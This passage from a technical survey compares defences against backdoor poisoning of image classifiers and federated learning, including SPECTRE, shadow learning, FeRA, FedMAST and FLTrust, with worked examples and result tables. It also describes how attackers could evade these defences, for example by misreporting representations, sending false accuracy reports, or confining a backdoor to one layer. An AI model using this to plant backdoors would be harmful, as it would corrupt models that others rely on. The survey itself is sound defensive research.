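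The filter scores each image with a given label as ((hᵢ − μ) · v)², where hᵢ is the image's representation, μ is the mean representation for that label, and v is the top eigenvector of the covariance of those representations. It removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the defender believes are poisoned, and the defender trains a new model on the rest.

Tran and colleagues also prove when this works. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

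‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then a threshold along v exists that fewer than a share ε of the clean points exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned points fall below. The weakness is in σ², which has to cover the largest variance in any direction, including directions unrelated to the backdoor.

### A shift that plain PCA misses

Suppose clean points in two dimensions have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. An attacker poisons 10% of the points, which shifts them by 6, or six standard deviations, along the second axis. A plot of that axis would show two separate groups, but the shift adds only 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 3.24 to the variance along it.

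| Points | Variance, first axis | Variance, second axis | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean points only | 100 | 1 | first axis |
| All points | 100 | 4.24 | first axis |
| All points, whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 4.24 | second axis |
| All points, whitened with their own covariance | 1 | 1 | none |

Plain PCA picks the first axis, where poisoned and clean points look the same. Removing the 15% of points with the highest scores would remove about 15% of each group, so 10% of the remaining points would still be poisoned. The shift would have to be at least 77 to meet the condition in the proof.

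Whitening rescales the points so that a chosen covariance C becomes 1 in every direction:

h̃ = C^(−1/2) (h − μ)

If C is the covariance of the clean points, the first axis shrinks by a factor of ten and the second becomes the top direction. With bell-shaped distributions, filtering out the top 15% of points along that direction removes all but about 2 in 100,000 of the poisoned points. One third of the removed points are clean, because the filter removes 1.5 times as many points as are poisoned.

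The last row of the table shows why the defender needs a robust estimate of the covariance. Whitening with the covariance of all the points scales the variance to 1 in every direction, including the one where the attacker added 3.24. The poisoned points still lie 6/√4.24, or about 2.9, from the clean mean, but PCA can no longer pick out that direction by its variance.

### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, built a filter around robust whitening. It treats the images with the suspected target label as follows:

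1. It projects the representations onto their top k directions. On CIFAR-10 they have 4,096 dimensions, and 5,000 images per label are too few to estimate a covariance that large.
2. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean majority with a robust estimator, which assumes that the clean data are Gaussian and stays accurate when a share ε of the points is corrupt.
3. It whitens all the points with these estimates.
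4. It gives each point an outlier score.
5. It removes the 1.5εn points with the highest scores.

The score in step 4, called the quantum entropy or QUE score, is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / trace(Q), where Q = exp( β(C̃ − I) / (‖C̃‖ − 1) )

Here C̃ is the covariance of the whitened points, ‖C̃‖ its largest eigenvalue and I the identity matrix. With β = 0, the score is the squared length of h̃ᵢ divided by k, so every direction counts equally. As β grows without limit, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use β = 4, which in the example above gives the second axis a weight of e⁴, or about 55, against 1 for the first. An intermediate β is useful because a trigger made of several parts can shift the poisoned points in more than one direction.

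The tests on CIFAR-10 include versions of the filter without whitening and with ordinary whitening. The table gives the number of poisoned images each version removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, one per poisoned image | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
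| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |

Ordinary whitening did better here than the two-dimensional example suggests, perhaps because the poisoned points still lie somewhat further out than most. But it missed more than half of them in three of the four cases.

SPECTRE is sensitive to k. With k fixed at 20, it caught no poisoned images in the worst case, so Hayase and colleagues choose the k that gives the highest average score after a trial removal. Results on other attacks are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean samples on a dataset of house-number images but not on CIFAR-10, and that its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image dataset.

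### Shadow learning: from images to clients

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) adapts SPECTRE to federated learning. Each client runs the model on its own images that have the suspected target label, averages the resulting representations and sends the average to the server. The server then scores clients the way SPECTRE scores images.

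The filter is one part of a method they call shadow learning, which trains two models:

1. A backbone model trains on the updates of all clients, without any defence, and is expected to learn the backdoor.
2. Once the backbone's accuracy on the target label has levelled off, the server computes the robust mean, the robust covariance and a score threshold from the clients' averages.
3. The server starts a shadow model from random weights and trains it only on clients that score below the threshold.
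4. It stops training the shadow model as soon as accuracy on the target label levels off.
5. To classify an input, it asks the backbone first. If the answer is the target label, the shadow model decides instead.

A backdoor causes other inputs to be classified as the target label, so every successful attack has to get past the shadow model. The backbone handles all other labels because it was trained on far more data. If the backbone's accuracy on the target label changes by more than two percentage points, the server treats this as a sign that the data have changed and trains a new shadow model.

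Early stopping helps only if the model learns the main task before the backdoor. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, a model trained with a malicious share of 3% reached 99% accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With a malicious share of 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. The filter is meant to reduce the malicious share enough for early stopping to work.

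If the operator doesn't know the target label, the server can train a shadow model for each candidate label and keep the models whose scores separate the clients most clearly. With a malicious share of 30%, this method always found the target label as long as the operator could rule out at least one of the ten labels.

### What the theorem requires

Wang and colleagues prove that the filter can sharply reduce the malicious share. They assume that the representations of honest clients are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution with covariance C, and those of malicious clients from another. Relative to C, the variance of the malicious group may not exceed some ξ < 1 in any direction. The distance between the two means, also relative to C, is

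ρ = ‖C^(−1/2) Δ‖

In the two-dimensional example, ρ is 6. Now choose any positive whole number m. The theorem needs a small enough malicious share ε, a separation of

ρ ≥ c_m √(log(1/ε) + ξ)

and a number of clients in the round of at least the order of

(d²/ε³) · polylog(d/ε)

where d is the number of dimensions and "polylog" is a power of a logarithm. With probability 9/10, the malicious share after filtering is then at most c′_m ε^m. For m = 3, a share of 10% would fall to 0.1% times the constant c′_m. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants.

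The theorem requires far more clients than the experiments used. When Wang and colleagues tested SPECTRE on its own, they reduced the representations to 32 dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d²/ε³ is then about 303,000 for a malicious share of 15% and about 11,000 for 45%. Their tests used 50 clients per round. The theorem therefore explains why robust whitening can work, but its guarantee does not cover the system they tested.

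The theorem's other assumptions are also restrictive. It models all honest clients with a single Gaussian, which implies that their data don't differ systematically, and it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps ρ small. A second result, on early stopping, covers only two-layer networks on clustered data and requires a malicious share of at most 1/(4(L − 1)) for L classes, which is 2.8% for ten classes.

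Wang and colleagues also construct a case like the two-dimensional example, in which poisoned points lie along a direction where clean points vary little. They show that neither plain PCA nor ordinary whitening lowers the malicious share in this case.

### Backdoor leakage

Filters miss some malicious updates, and over many rounds the missed ones add up. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. If each round has 50 clients and 3% of clients are malicious, a round includes 1.5 malicious clients on average. A filter that caught 95% of them would still let one through about every 13 rounds, or 900 over 12,000 rounds. Honest clients hold no images with the trigger, so training on their data doesn't directly teach the model to ignore it.

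In runs of 12,000 rounds with a malicious share of 3%, the attack success rate approached 100% on EMNIST and CIFAR-10 under every existing defence tested. It approached about 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny ImageNet, two image datasets with more classes. Under shadow learning, the rate was at most 3.0% on all four datasets.

They also tested higher malicious shares over 1,200 rounds, with similar data on all clients. Malicious clients held ten images with a black square in the corner, such as 7s labelled as 1s. The comparison includes RFA, which replaces the mean with the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates). It also includes CRFL, which clips and adds noise during training, then combines the predictions of many noisy copies of the model. One version of SPECTRE used clients' gradients and the other used their average representations. The tables show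 attack success rates by malicious share.

| EMNIST | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, with or without clipping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RFA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CRFL | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| SPECTRE, gradients | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
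| SPECTRE, representations | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Shadow learning | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% |

| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| Clipping and noise | 91.4% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| RFA | 93.5% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 92.5% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| FoolsGold | 89.7% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
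| CRFL | 88.4% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| SPECTRE, gradients | 87.5% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| SPECTRE, representations | 75.8% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Shadow learning | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.7% | 18.7% |

SPECTRE by itself failed almost as badly as the other filters, so the tables don't show that covariance filtering beats them. Shadow learning adds a model that stops training before the malicious updates that get past the filter can implant the backdoor, and a second model that keeps accuracy high. On EMNIST, SPECTRE with early stopping alone also gave a good balance between accuracy and attack success, but it did much worse when the clients' data changed over time.

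The setting is unfavourable to FoolsGold, which relies on honest clients having different data. FLAME's failure is more surprising, since Nguyen and colleagues reported attack success rates near zero. But in many of their tests the attack lasted far fewer rounds. Here the attackers took part in almost every round, and they trained normally on a few poisoned images, so their updates probably looked much like honest ones.

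Wang and colleagues also set the assumed malicious share to the true share, which a real operator wouldn't know. The server sets its threshold to reject 1.5 times that share of the clients. With a share of 45%, it rejects about 34 of 50 clients, at least 11 of them honest.

### Clients with different data

An average over images with one label is fairly stable even when clients hold different mixes of labels. In a variant that Wang and colleagues call user-level, each client instead averages over all its images, so it doesn't have to reveal anything about a particular label. This works when clients have similar data. On EMNIST, attack success rose only to between 2.2% and 13.4%. The results are much worse when each client holds the characters of one writer, as in the original dataset:

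| What clients send | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One representation per target-label image | 1.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Average over target-label images | 3.1% | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| Average over all images | 57.2% | 59.1% | 67.6% | 73.6% |

When each client had images from only four classes, attack success against the user-level variant ranged from 67.6% to 98.3%. The average then mostly reflects which classes a client holds, which hides the effect of ten poisoned images. The most effective version also reveals the most about clients' data, because the server gets a separate vector for every target-label image. The middle version still exposes a single image if a client has only one with that label.

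Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise to everything clients send, as some privacy methods do. When all clients had similar data and the noise variance was 0.01, main-task accuracy on EMNIST stayed above 99% and the attack success rate was at most 4.2%.

### Do clients report their representations truthfully?

Shadow learning filters clients using a vector that each client computes itself. Wang and colleagues allow malicious clients to train on any data but assume that they otherwise follow the protocol, which trusted hardware could enforce. Without such hardware, a client can send a poisoned update together with the average representation of its clean images. The client would pass because the filter never compares the two.

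A malicious client can make its average less unusual without misreporting it. In these experiments, at least when clients had similar data, all of a malicious client's target-label images carried the trigger. If the client kept ten ordinary 1s alongside its ten poisoned ones, the shift in its average would roughly halve.

The server also relies on clients to report their accuracy on the target label, and it uses a plain average of these reports to decide when the backbone has levelled off or the data have changed. If two of 50 clients switch their reports from 100% to 0%, the average falls by four points, twice the change that triggers a new shadow model. An attacker could use this to restart the shadow model repeatedly.

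The appendix tests other kinds of adaptive attack, all on EMNIST:

- Attackers knew when the server computed its filter and concentrated their clients in those 30 rounds out of every 150, with an average malicious share of 30%. Attack success stayed below 5% as long as the share in those rounds was under 40%. It rose until the share reached about 60%, then fell again, because too few malicious clients were left for the other rounds.
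- Attackers trained their models to give triggered images representations close to those of ordinary target-label images. The highest attack success rate was 7.0%, compared with 5.0% without this step.
- Honest clients gradually had fewer target-label images, while malicious clients kept theirs. Attack success reached 14.7% when honest clients had five such images each and 74.6% when they had one. Stopping the shadow model earlier lowered these figures to 4.2% and 33.8%, at a cost of about one percentage point of accuracy.

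The last case needs no clever attacker, because the filter weakens whenever the target label becomes rare among honest clients.

### Letting the server compute the representations

The server can avoid false reports by running the clients' models itself. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) takes this approach in FeRA (Federated Representative-Attention). The server keeps 64 images and runs them through the global model and every client's model. For each client, it computes how the representations differ from the global model's and takes the top eigenvalue of the covariance of these differences.

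SPECTRE looks for clients that lie far from the others. FeRA mainly looks for clients whose representations vary too little from image to image. Obioma and colleagues observed that backdoor training makes a model's representations less varied, and argue that this comes from mapping triggered inputs to a small region. FeRA flags a client if all three of these conditions hold:

- Its score for variance and overall change is in the lower half of the round.
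- The cosine similarity between its model and the global model is in the lower half.
- Its highest similarity to another client is in the top 40%.

A second filter flags clients whose top eigenvalue is far above the median, to catch attackers that scale their updates. The server gives flagged clients a tenth of their normal weight instead of rejecting them, which limits the damage from false alarms. False alarms are likely under this rule. If its three conditions were independent, about 10% of clients would meet all of them in a round without an attack.

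On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 1.7% over eight attacks with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. With a parameter of 0.1, which makes clients' data differ much more, the average was 7.6% and the worst attack reached 18.7%. Against Anticipate, an attack that adds variance to its updates, the first filter alone left the attack success rate at 95.5%. Adding the second filter reduced it to 1.8%.

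The 64 images don't have to resemble the clients' data. With images from CIFAR-100 as the reference for CIFAR-10, the success rate of one attack rose only from 1.4% to 3.6%. But the main CIFAR-10 tests ran attacks for 100 rounds, after 2,000 rounds of clean training. Backdoor leakage would have had little time to appear, especially since a flagged attacker keeps a tenth of its influence.

### Filtering the updates instead

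A server without any images can look for outliers among the updates. Examples A and B have too few clients to estimate a robust covariance, but the simpler score of Tran and colleagues can illustrate the filtering. With two attackers among five clients, their rule removes three updates, at least one of them from an honest client.

| | Example A (different data) | Example B (similar data) |
|---|---|---|
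| Scores of honest clients 1, 2 and 3 | 0.02, 1.33, 0.17 | 0.30, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Score of each attacker | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Clients removed | honest client 2 and both attackers | honest client 1 and both attackers |
| Average of the rest | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.96, 0.14, 0.14) |

The rule catches all four attackers. Losing one honest client hardly matters in Example B, but in Example A the server loses the only client that raises the second coordinate. That client gets the highest score because it differs most from the sybils. If the operator expected only one attacker and removed one update, the removed update would be the honest client's.

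*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead compares client updates with past aggregated updates. The server keeps the last 50 aggregated updates and uses PCA to find the main directions in which training has been moving. It projects new client updates onto these directions and applies Krum's distance rule to the projections. It then rejects updates with too large a component outside these directions and averages the rest.

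The test used CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and two attackers among the ten clients in each round. The table gives main-task accuracy averaged over all rounds, so the values are lower than final accuracy.

| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attack that imitates past directions | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.1% | 39.6% | 53.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 55.8% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
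| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.4% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% | 49.7% | 46.4% |

SpectralKrum did worse overall than the much simpler rules in the table. It came close to Multi-Krum only against some attacks, and it took about 1.3 seconds per round compared with 8 milliseconds. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no advantage when malicious updates stay within the usual directions, as with label flipping. They also acknowledge that they tested it on only one dataset and one small network, against attackers that didn't track the server's PCA in real time.

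Its low accuracy without an attack may come from the threshold. The server sets the threshold from past averages, in which much of the noise of single clients has cancelled out, but applies it to single clients' updates. Many honest updates would therefore exceed it, and if all of them do, the pseudocode keeps only one. The published settings also conflict, because they specify 50 directions but leave only 40 updates in the buffer after trimming. According to the text, the server should fall back on the median in that case.

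### Following each client's spectrum over time

Like FoolsGold, a spectral filter can add up evidence about each client over many rounds. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, apply this to the singular values of each client's update. Their filter, FedMAST, takes the weight changes in three late stages of the network and measures how evenly the singular values are spread. For each client, it computes

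s = (normalised entropy) − (normalised share of the largest singular value)

where both terms are averages over the stages, measured relative to the other clients in the round. A positive s means that the client's changes are spread over more directions than usual. The server keeps a running value, D ← 0.7D + 0.3s, which it updates each time the client takes part. After five appearances, it flags the client if D exceeds both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of all clients with enough appearances. Because D keeps the sign of s, a small but steady drift builds up while random variation tends to cancel.

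FedMAST combines this with 22 other measurements of each update. The spectral part was essential against an attack that aligns each layer of the malicious update with honest ones. It flagged 89.0% of these malicious updates, while none of the other measurements flagged more than 1.8%. Removing it raised the attack's success rate from 1.2% to 24.1%. Against another attack, 3DFed, the other measurements flagged every malicious update and the spectral part flagged none.

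Over the last 100 of 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, attack success under FedMAST was between 0.9% and 2.6% for six attacks. It was 1.0% for an attack designed to evade FedMAST's other measurements, compared with 26.2% under FLAME. The filter accounts for only part of this result, because when it flags a round as suspicious, the server also replaces the average with the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates. The server did this in more than half of the rounds under every attack.

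The main drawback is that the filter also rejects honest clients' updates. FedMAST rejected between 4.2% and 23.8% of honest updates, depending on the attack. The errors were concentrated on a few clients, five of whom had 69.2% of their updates rejected, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. With more uneven data, the share of honest updates rejected reached 29.4%.

The main tests also started from a record of 50 rounds without an attack. In a test without this record, the server accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds and rejected all of them afterwards. Like FoolsGold, FedMAST can't track an attacker who registers under new names. Subramanian and colleagues leave to future work this kind of attacker, attackers that optimise against the spectral record, and longer attacks. The server accepted 7.7% of the updates from the layer-aligned attack, and 200 rounds are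 too few to tell whether these would eventually add up to a working backdoor.

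## FLTrust: scoring clients against a small trusted dataset

Most of the filters so far judge clients by comparing them with each other, so attackers have some influence over what counts as normal. In FLTrust, the server compares clients with its own update instead. It collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it in every round just as a client would. The more closely a client's update agrees in direction with the server's, the more weight the client gets.

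An attacker can't change the server's update within a round, so adding malicious clients doesn't lower any honest client's score. It does lower the honest clients' share of the total. If h honest clients have an average score of a, and m malicious clients have an average score of b, the malicious clients get a share of

m·b / (m·b + h·a)

of the weight. With 90 malicious clients scoring 0.05 and 10 honest ones scoring 0.5, that share is 47%. FLTrust therefore has no fixed limit at half the clients, as FLAME does, and its protection depends on the gap between the scores. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, go further with a different method that also uses trusted server data. They need only one honest client besides the server.

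Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the training process and can send any vector, but can't tamper with the server or the root data. They consider about 100 root examples enough, and staff could label that many by hand. Google produced such a dataset for its keyboard predictions by having employees type on the keyboard.

### The rule

1. The server sends out the global model w, and each client i returns its update Δᵢ. The server trains on the root dataset with the same settings, which gives it an update Δ₀.
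2. Each client gets a trust score, its cosine similarity to the server's update, with negative values set to zero: TSᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)).
3. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and adds the result to the global model:

w_new = w + α · (1 / Σⱼ TSⱼ) · Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ

Here α is the learning rate for the global model. The server's own update determines the clients' trust scores and the length to which their updates are scaled, but it is not included in the average.

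Unlike clipping, step 3 also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients. The formula is undefined when every score is zero, so an implementation needs a rule for that case. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) have the server apply its own update when this happens.

In FLTrust, the server makes one comparison per client, whereas FoolsGold compares every pair of clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust increased running time by 6.4% in a small system that trained only the last layer of a network.

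### Example A with three references

The result in Example A depends on the direction of the server's update. The values in the table are for a server update of length 1 and α = 1.

| Server's direction | Scores of honest clients 1, 2 and 3 | Score of each sybil | Sybils' share of the weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0 | 0% | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.82, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.16 | 17% | (0.52, 0.08, 0.21) |
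| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 55% | (0.78, −0.44, 0) |

If the reference represents all three honest clients equally, FLTrust gives the same result as the honest clients alone. If the root dataset contains only the kind of data that honest client 1 holds, the server ignores the other two honest clients and gives the sybils most of the weight. The second coordinate then moves backwards more than three times as far as under plain averaging, which gave (0.44, −0.12, 0.2). The sybils start to gain weight once the reference's first coordinate is more than a third larger than its second.

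Example B is easier. If the server's update points in the direction of the honest average, each attacker scores about 0.1 and together they get 6% of the weight. The result is (0.91, 0.12, 0.12), close to the honest average of (0.97, 0.09, 0.09). FoolsGold failed on B and FLAME failed on A. FLTrust can handle both, but only with a suitable reference.

### What each part contributes

Cao and colleagues changed or removed parts of the rule in tests on MNIST with uneven data. The table gives error rates on ordinary images.

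| Version | No attack | Label flipping | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root data only, no clients | 21% | – | – | – | – |
| Server's update included in the average | 7% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 94% |
| Negative scores kept | 28% | 90% | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| No rescaling | 5% | 6% | 8% | 94% | 6% |
| Only long updates rescaled | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| FLTrust | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

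In the Trim attack, malicious clients send updates that push the trimmed mean or the median as far as possible in the wrong direction. Cao and colleagues designed the adaptive attack to target FLTrust.

Setting negative scores to zero matters most. A negative score reverses the client's update, which by itself would help, but it also reduces the sum of scores that the server divides by. Suppose the server's direction in Example A is (1, 1, 1) and both sybils send the opposite. Each sybil scores −1 and each of the three honest clients scores 0.58, so the scores add up to about −0.27. Dividing by this small negative number turns the global update into roughly −6.5 · (1, 1, 1), a large step backwards.

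Rescaling is essential against the Scaling attack but makes little difference otherwise. Lengthening short updates, in addition to shortening long ones, lowered the error rate by at most one percentage point, so there is little reason to do it.

The server still needs the clients, because training on root data alone gives a 21% error. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a larger gap for a related method. Training on 100 trusted images alone reached at most 28.7% accuracy, while federated training with a trusted set of the same size reached 89.4%, even with 60% of the clients flipping their labels.

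### Results on six datasets

The main experiments had 100 clients, or fewer on the two smallest datasets, and 20% of them were malicious. Every client trained for one step in every round. Cao and colleagues drew the 100 root examples at random from the same pool as the clients' data, which gave the server a nearly ideal reference. The table again gives error rates, except in the last column.

| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, Trim attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, Trim attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | FLTrust, Scaling attack success |
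|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even data | 4% | 16% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| MNIST, uneven data | 4% | 28% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 90% | 11% | 14% | 14% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 81% | 18% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Phone sensors (human activity) | 3% | 32% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 10% | 64% | 10% | 13% | 13% | 3% |

FLTrust's error under any untargeted attack was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the Trim attack raised the trimmed mean's error to 72% and the median's to 75%. In tests with 50 to 500 root examples on MNIST, 100 were enough, and adding more helped only slightly.

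The share of malicious clients FLTrust can tolerate is less certain, because the paper gives two limits for MNIST with uneven data. One passage gives 90% for both existing and adaptive attacks, while another gives "over 40%" for the adaptive attack. The abstract gives a more cautious range of 40% to 60%, which fits the limits for the other datasets of up to 60% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 40% on the phone sensor data.

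The CIFAR-10 results have also proved hard to reproduce. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, built on the official code. With no attack, they came close to the original accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but reached only 53% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82% in the original. Under the Krum and Trim attacks, their CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 32%. They suspect that the original experiment used an undisclosed starting model or extra image processing.

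### The designers' adaptive attack

FLTrust ignores the length of a client's update, so an attacker can gain only by choosing its direction. An update that points directly against the server's gets a score of zero and has no effect. If an attacker's update is at an angle θ to the server's, its score is cos θ and its component perpendicular to the server's update is proportional to sin θ. The product cos θ sin θ is largest at 45 degrees, where the score is still 0.71. When malicious clients hold most of the weight, larger angles work better, because the server divides by the total score.

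Cao and colleagues search for good directions numerically. If g is the global update without the attack, g′ the update with it, and s the vector of signs (+1 or −1) of g's coordinates, the attacker tries to maximise

s · (g − g′)

This pushes every parameter away from the direction it should move. The attack starts from the updates of the Trim attack and improves one malicious client's update at a time, taking 100 steps per client. At each step, it tries a random change, measures the effect on the objective and moves the update accordingly.

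On all six datasets, the error rates under the adaptive attack equal those under the Trim attack to the nearest percentage point, so the search did not measurably improve on its starting point. The search may have been too crude, since 100 random directions cover little of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. With the published settings, the trial change for the CIFAR-10 network, which has about 270,000 parameters, is also nearly twice as long as the vector it is supposed to adjust.

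The search did help the attacker when the root data were poor. On MNIST with uneven data, when 80% of the root examples came from one class, the Trim attack raised the error to 16% and the adaptive attack raised it to 90%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes one whose updates keep high trust scores over many rounds.

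### Root data that don't match the clients' data

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of a biased root dataset by drawing a growing share of its examples from a single class. Each cell gives the error rate without an attack, then the error rate under the adaptive attack.

| Dataset | Balanced | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uneven data | 5% / 6% | 6% / 8% | 8% / 13% | 11% / 90% | 80% / 90% |
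| Fashion-MNIST | 11% / 14% | 12% / 16% | 15% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% / 20% | 18% / 27% | 21% / 68% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| Phone sensors | 4% / 5% | 6% / 6% | 6% / 9% | 7% / 48% | 48% / 48% |
| CH-MNIST | 10% / 13% | 11% / 14% | 13% / 89% | 13% / 89% | 89% / 89% |

A moderate bias does little harm, but at 60% the protection fails on three of the five datasets. This failure is almost impossible to detect from performance without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rises only from 11% to 15% when there is no attack, but an attacker can now raise it to 90%.

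*XFED* (2026) found the same pattern on Purchase, another classification dataset. Drawing more of the root examples from one class lowered accuracy when there was no attack and made FLTrust easier to attack. All the paper's other FLTrust tests drew only 10% of the root examples from a single class. Published results often assume a root dataset this good, which an operator may not have.

An operator can easily check the mix of labels in the root data, but will find it harder to tell whether employees type like the public or whether one hospital's photographs resemble another's. When clients differ a lot, a single reference may not suit them all. Rassou and Gonzalez therefore group clients with similar data, run FLTrust within each group using that group's own root dataset, and combine the results with an ordinary averaging method. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the Trim attack from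 33% to 52%.

Their test favoured the grouped version, because they sorted the clients by most common label and gave each of the ten groups 100 root examples, ten times as many in total as plain FLTrust had. When they divided 100 examples among the ten groups on MNIST, accuracy without an attack fell from 96% to 79%. On wildlife photographs from three African regions, plain averaging did better than both versions, even under attack. The Trim attack cut FLTrust's accuracy there from 64% to 43%, and the grouped version's from 65% to 60%.

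### Why a backdoor update can agree with the server's

Root images carry no trigger, so the server's update contains little information about how the model should respond to one. Suppose a malicious client poisons 20% of its data, and the clean and poisoned examples push the model in perpendicular directions with equal force. Its update is then 0.8 parts clean and 0.2 parts poisoned. If the server's update points in the clean direction, the cosine similarity is

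0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.97

The backdoor lowers the attacker's score only by making the update longer, and the reduction is 3% when 20% of the data is poisoned.

Perifanis and Pavlidis measured a larger drop. They first trained an image network centrally on sketches of ten kinds of object. Ten clients with uneven data then trained its last layer for 50 rounds. Malicious clients put a trigger on 20% of their sketches and labelled them donuts. The server kept 1,000 images from the central training as root data.

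| Malicious clients | Average score, honest and malicious | Malicious share of the weight, plain averaging → FLTrust | Attack success, plain averaging → FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.39 and 0.19 | 9.8% → 5.1% | 0.7% → 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.42 and 0.22 | 34.3% → 18.2% | 21.9% → 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.43 and 0.16 | 50.1% → 26.6% | 31.3% → 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | – and 0.25 | 100% → 100% | 54.7% → 50.2% |

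Malicious clients scored at most about half as high as honest ones, perhaps because the model already classified ordinary sketches well and had far more to learn from the poisoned ones. But no client scored zero, so the server never excluded anyone. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of the protection to rescaling, because attack success fell by more than the malicious clients' weight did. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising when training ended, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds. When every client was malicious, FLTrust could only redistribute weight among poisoned updates.

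The backdoor was fairly weak in this setting, since attack success reached only 54.7% even with every client malicious and no defence. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested stronger triggers on systems that detect attacks in network traffic. They used ten clients, with up to two malicious in the main tests. The root dataset was separate and had at least 1,024 examples, and they ran each setting six times. The trigger added a fixed amount to some of the traffic features. When that amount was half a standard deviation, FLTrust reduced attack success from 40% to 23%. At two or more standard deviations, the attack succeeded almost every time with or without a defence.

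In the hardest setting tested, with a trigger of five standard deviations, the attack success rate was 93% under FLTrust and 95% under plain averaging. FLTrust still protected the main task, with an F1 score averaged over all classes (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of 0.63, compared with 0.30 under plain averaging. On another traffic dataset, however, FLTrust reduced the success rate of an equally strong trigger from 99.9% to 58.6%.

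These figures are far worse than the 3% or less that Cao and colleagues measured. The only backdoor attack they tested multiplied each malicious update by the number of clients, and rescaling cancels that multiplication. Rescaling weakens an attack much less when the attacker doesn't scale its updates.

*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) found that FLTrust weakened most of the backdoors tested, but warned that an attacker can confine a backdoor to one layer, where it may barely affect the cosine similarity of the whole update.

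### What the theorem proves

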